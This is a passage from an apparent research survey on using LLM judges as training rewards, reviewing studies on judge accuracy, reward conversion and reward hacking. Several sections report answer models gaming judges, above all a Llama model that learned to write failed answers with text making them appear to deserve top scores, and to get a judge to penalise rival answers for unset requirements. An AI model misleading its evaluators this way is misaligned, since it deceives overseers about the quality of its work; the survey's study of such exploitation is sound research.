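The comparisons so far measure how often a judge picks the right answer in each of a fixed set of pairs. That accuracy is only a proxy for how well the judge works as a source of reward for training another model.

Papers usually call the model being trained the policy, but this section calls it the *answer model* to avoid confusion with the judge. The answer model writes several answers to a request, the judge scores each one, and GRPO makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This loop repeats for hundreds of steps, with new answers each time, while the judge's weights stay fixed.

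### Why training finds a judge's errors

Training a model against the judge changes the model's answers in whatever direction raises the judge's score, whereas nobody has optimised the answers in a benchmark this way.

Random errors by the judge do limited harm. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and is correct with probability $c$, whatever the answer contains. Right answers then get an average reward of $c$ and wrong ones $1-c$, a difference of $2c-1$. The difference is 0.4 for a judge that is correct 70% of the time and 0.6 for one that is correct 80% of the time. Both judges push the answer model in the same direction, but the less accurate one gives a weaker and noisier signal.

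Errors that depend on what the answer contains are worse, because the answer model can learn to cause them. Write the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, $s(x,a) = q(x,a) + \varepsilon(x,a)$. If training maximises the average score minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best answer model has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\; e^{q(x,a)/\beta}\; e^{\varepsilon(x,a)/\beta}$$

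In training, a point the judge gives by mistake counts as much as a point it gives for quality. Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses a trick that earns a 9 from the judge, while ordinary answers earn a 6. A benchmark with a thousand pairs would probably contain no example of the trick, so the judge's measured accuracy wouldn't fall. But with $\beta = 0.3$, the trick becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to ordinary answers, and would appear in 69% of the trained model's output. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would keep the trick to 0.2% of the output, but would limit the gain for a truly better answer just as much.

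### Reasoning judges and a reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges by using them to train other models. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the truth. This reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges. They then trained answer models against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results on 1,000 new requests. If the small judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the answer model is exploiting the small judge.

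All the small judges started from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had verdict-only SFT on the scores. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, had two stages of training:

1. **Distillation** on the reference judge's reasoning traces and scores.
2. **GRPO**, with a reward that shrinks as the judge's score moves away from the reference score.

The second stage, GRPO, helped mainly with formatting. It cut the share of the judges' outputs that were malformed, for example by endless repetition, from 5–10% after distillation to under 1%.

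The answer models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained for up to 1,200 steps. With a reasoning judge, a run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran only the judge.

Answer models soon exploited the non-reasoning judges. Most of the answer models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. This happened with judges of every size, though with larger judges the collapse came later and from a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to training with the 14B judge didn't prevent this at any of the four weights Liu and colleagues tried.

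The reference judge's scores kept rising for answer models trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to produce this rise, and answer models trained against it eventually got worse.

The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column describes the reference judge's scores for the answer models at the end of training.

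| Judge | Agreement | Final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given scoring criteria for each request | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 89.3 | high |

A judge's agreement with the reference poorly predicted what happened when it was used to train answer models. The 14B judge agreed with the reference more closely than the distilled 4B judge did, and it had the highest agreement of all when it used scoring criteria written by gpt-oss-120b. Answer models exploited the 14B judge both with and without those criteria. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the distilled one led to high final scores.

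### High scores for misleading answers

Liu and colleagues read the output of the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to get high scores by misleading judges. Its answers failed to do what the user wanted but contained text that made them seem to deserve a high score. All 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. The judge's prompt already included a warning against answers written to win a high score, but gpt-oss-120b still rewarded them after several further revisions of the prompt.

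The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The table gives percentage scores, statistically adjusted for length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
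| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

By these figures, an 8B model from 2024 writes about as well as o3. Without the adjustment, the Llama model trained against the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well above o3. It too had learned to mislead, partly by getting GPT-4.1 to penalise the other answer for requirements the user never set. The other two answer models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

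Liu and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective, and that supervising the reasoning process may be more useful than supervising only the outcome. But given the misleading answers, the result could also be explained by shared weaknesses. A judge distilled from gpt-oss-120b may inherit its weaknesses, so an answer model that learns to fool the distilled judge also fools gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained without those traces would have different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b would mark down answers that exploit them. Under either explanation, a high score from the reference judge is weak evidence that the distilled judges are better. The slow rise in the first several hundred steps may reflect real improvement, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell when the answer model began relying on misleading answers.

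Answer models trained with judges that wrote longer traces also received higher scores from the reference judge. Liu and colleagues distilled 8B judges on shorter traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote at lower effort settings. A judge with traces of about 43 tokens had an agreement of 79.9, and answer models exploited it severely. One with traces of about 200 tokens did better, but on average not as well as the main 8B judge, whose traces averaged 982 tokens. The same ambiguity applies here, since a longer trace copies more of the reference judge's reasoning, including its mistakes.

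The results are unfavourable to the claim that judges should learn to reason by reinforcement learning. Answer models exploited the judges trained with GRPO alone, and GRPO after distillation mostly repaired formatting. The study doesn't include an answer model trained against a judge that had distillation but no GRPO, so it can't show whether the GRPO stage was needed.

### Gains that an answer key confirms

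*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, reports better results. The researchers, who also developed J1, used J1's training method to train Qwen3-32B as a judge, then used that judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems. They tested the smaller model on contest problems with known solutions, so it could not score well by misleading a judge.

The judge learned from 18,774 solutions that Qwen3-1.7B itself had written, which gpt-oss-120b labelled as correct or incorrect. The 3,000 problems had final answers, such as equations, that are hard for a program to check. The judges in the table had no reference answers. The maths column averages five contests, and all scores are percentages.

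| Source of the reward | Maths contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-1.7B before training) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7B) | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted to judge its own answers | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained by RL on the answer model's solutions | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained by RL on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | 41.1 | – |
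| Qwen3-32B, trained by RL on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4 | – |

The trained judge scored 7.3 points higher than the best scalar model. The scalar models were much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but size can't fully explain the gap because the prompted 1.7B judge also beat them. However, a prompted Llama-3.1-8B judge scored 35.7%, no better than a scalar model built from the same model.

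Training the 32B judge added only 1.5 points over prompting it, and most of that came from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the scores were 33.3% with the trained judge and 26.7% with the prompted one. Those scores look like 10 and 8 problems solved out of 30 in a single run, although Whitehouse and colleagues describe averaging 16 runs. Without that contest, the trained judge leads the prompted one by only 0.3 points but still leads the best scalar model by 6.6. These results therefore support using a reasoning judge much more strongly than they support training it by reinforcement learning.

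The judge improved far more than the answer model did. Its accuracy on new solutions from Qwen3-1.7B rose from 70% to 81%. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the difference partly to groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. The same training barely changed the accuracy of a 1.7B judge, which went from 56.6% to 56.9%. They conclude that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the model it trains.

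The source of the judge's training solutions also mattered. The two judges trained on other models' solutions got better at judging new solutions from those models, but when used as rewards they did slightly worse than the prompted judge. A developer who downloads a trained judge is in much the same position, because the judge has probably never seen answers from the developer's own model.

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared a judge that sees the reference answer with Math-Verify, a program that checks final answers by fixed rules. On the hard-to-check problems, the trained judge led to a contest average of 43.2%, compared with 35.7% for Math-Verify, but Math-Verify is known to fail on those problems. On problems it can check, the gap was 1.2 points (40.9% to 39.6%).

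The RLLM experiments on open-ended requests used only prompted judges. With Qwen3-1.7B as both judge and answer model, training on rewards from pairwise judging matched or beat training on rewards from a strong scalar model, as measured by AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-V2. Both benchmarks use language models to pick the winner, so these results are not checked against an answer key.

### Benchmark accuracy and useful rewards

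Hu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *CE-RM* that there is a gap between judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in reinforcement learning, for two reasons. Most judges compare pairs of answers, whereas GRPO needs a score for every answer. Judges also tend to generate their criteria while reading an answer, so they may apply different standards to two answers to the same request.

Hu and colleagues' judge, CE-RM-4B, writes its criteria from the request alone and then applies them to each answer separately. They first trained it briefly with SFT on a stronger model's output, then with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs, rewarding both the criteria and the evaluations. They then used the judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, in groups of eight answers. Accuracy in the table is the judge's average over five benchmarks.

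| Source of the reward | Judge's accuracy | Arena-Hard v0.1 | V2, hard prompts | V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B before training) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 56.5 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Similar judge without shared criteria | – | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Shared criteria seem to help, since the judge without them did worse on all three tests. But the table doesn't show the gap between benchmark accuracy and usefulness as a reward that Hu and colleagues set out to explain. CE-RM-4B was far more accurate than CompassJudger1-32B on benchmarks, and it was also the better reward. Hu and colleagues didn't use any pairwise judge as a reward, so the experiment can't show that pairwise judging causes the gap.

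Arena-Hard is also the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' Llama model misled the judge, and the largest gain is again in creative writing. Hu and colleagues trained for only 250 steps, far fewer than it took for scores to rise sharply in the other study, so their answer model may not have trained long enough to learn such a strategy. Reading a sample of its answers would help show whether it did.

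Zhang and colleagues show more clearly that less accurate judgments can train a better model. In their study of medical and scientific answers, the prompted judge assessed each criterion with either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the scores matched the reference labels less often than the verdicts did in all four settings. Yet training with the scores produced the better answer model in seven of eight comparisons.

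The likely reason is that scores leave fewer ties. If six of eight answers earn 0.8 and the others earn 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO treats those six answers the same. A finer scale separates them, even if some of their scores are slightly wrong. Most differences between the answer models were small, though, at around 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

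To use a pairwise judge as a reward, developers have to turn its verdicts into a number for each answer. One common method compares each answer with a single reference answer and uses the probability that the judge prefers the new answer as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that this method wastes much of a reasoning judge's ability. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a judge and a scalar reward model on the same 40,500 human preferences, using human-written explanations as the judge's traces. The judge was clearly better than the scalar model at ranking answers, but only slightly better as a reward.

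However, as in the experiments on prompted judges, a judge is nearly certain of its verdict once it has written a trace. If four answers get probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02, GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.59, +0.59, +0.56 and −1.73. The answer model therefore learns to avoid the worst answer but learns almost nothing about which of the others is best.

Wang and colleagues instead reward an answer for the number of comparisons it wins. In one version, the sampled answers compete with one another:

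$$r(x, a_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[a_i \succ a_j]$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. If the judge ranks the four answers consistently, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the other version, each answer competes with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers written beforehand by a reference model.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as the answer model, with an 8B judge and an 8B scalar model.

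| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-V2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Judge, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Judge, wins against the other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, majority of eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

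The improvement on MATH-500 is reassuring because those problems have known answers, but some of the gain may come from extra compute. For eight sampled answers, the probability method needs eight comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28 and using eight anchors takes 64. Taking eight votes on each anchor comparison raises the total to 512. Averaging the verdict probability over the same eight anchors would have been a fairer baseline.

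When four sampled answers are compared with each other and the judge is consistent, their win counts are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the answers are nearly identical or far apart in quality. These counts therefore don't show how much better one answer is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins does. Counting wins against anchors can show this, since two good answers can both beat most of the anchors. This may be why anchors did slightly better on all three tests.

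Liu and colleagues also used win rates within each group for their pairwise judge, and training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as sources of reward

None of these studies trains separate judges by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from the same model and labels, then uses each as the reward for the same answer model. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they have no DPO judge and no judge trained only by distillation. Their reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differ in training method. RLLM compares a judge trained by reinforcement learning with the same model when it is only prompted, but has no fine-tuned version. RRC's judges had only supervised training. Hu and colleagues measured their judge's benchmark accuracy after SFT, but didn't use that version to train an answer model.

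Supervised training can produce a usable reward. RRC is one example, and FARE-20B, trained by rejection sampling, worked well at checking answers against references.

Some developers choose reinforcement learning for convenience. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used judges to reward a small model during pretraining, the stage at which models normally just learn to predict text. They trained one of the judges, based on Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO because GRPO needs no worked examples of reasoning. They made the labels easily, for instance by having another model spoil a passage so that the original was better. Training reduced the judge's tendency to prefer passages that felt complete over passages that fitted the context. They don't report a version of the judge trained by SFT.

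A fair comparison would also have to grade the answer models in a way that misleading text can't influence, such as with an answer key or careful human readers. If gpt-oss-120b and Arena-Hard had been the only checks, the Llama model that learned to mislead judges would have looked like a success.
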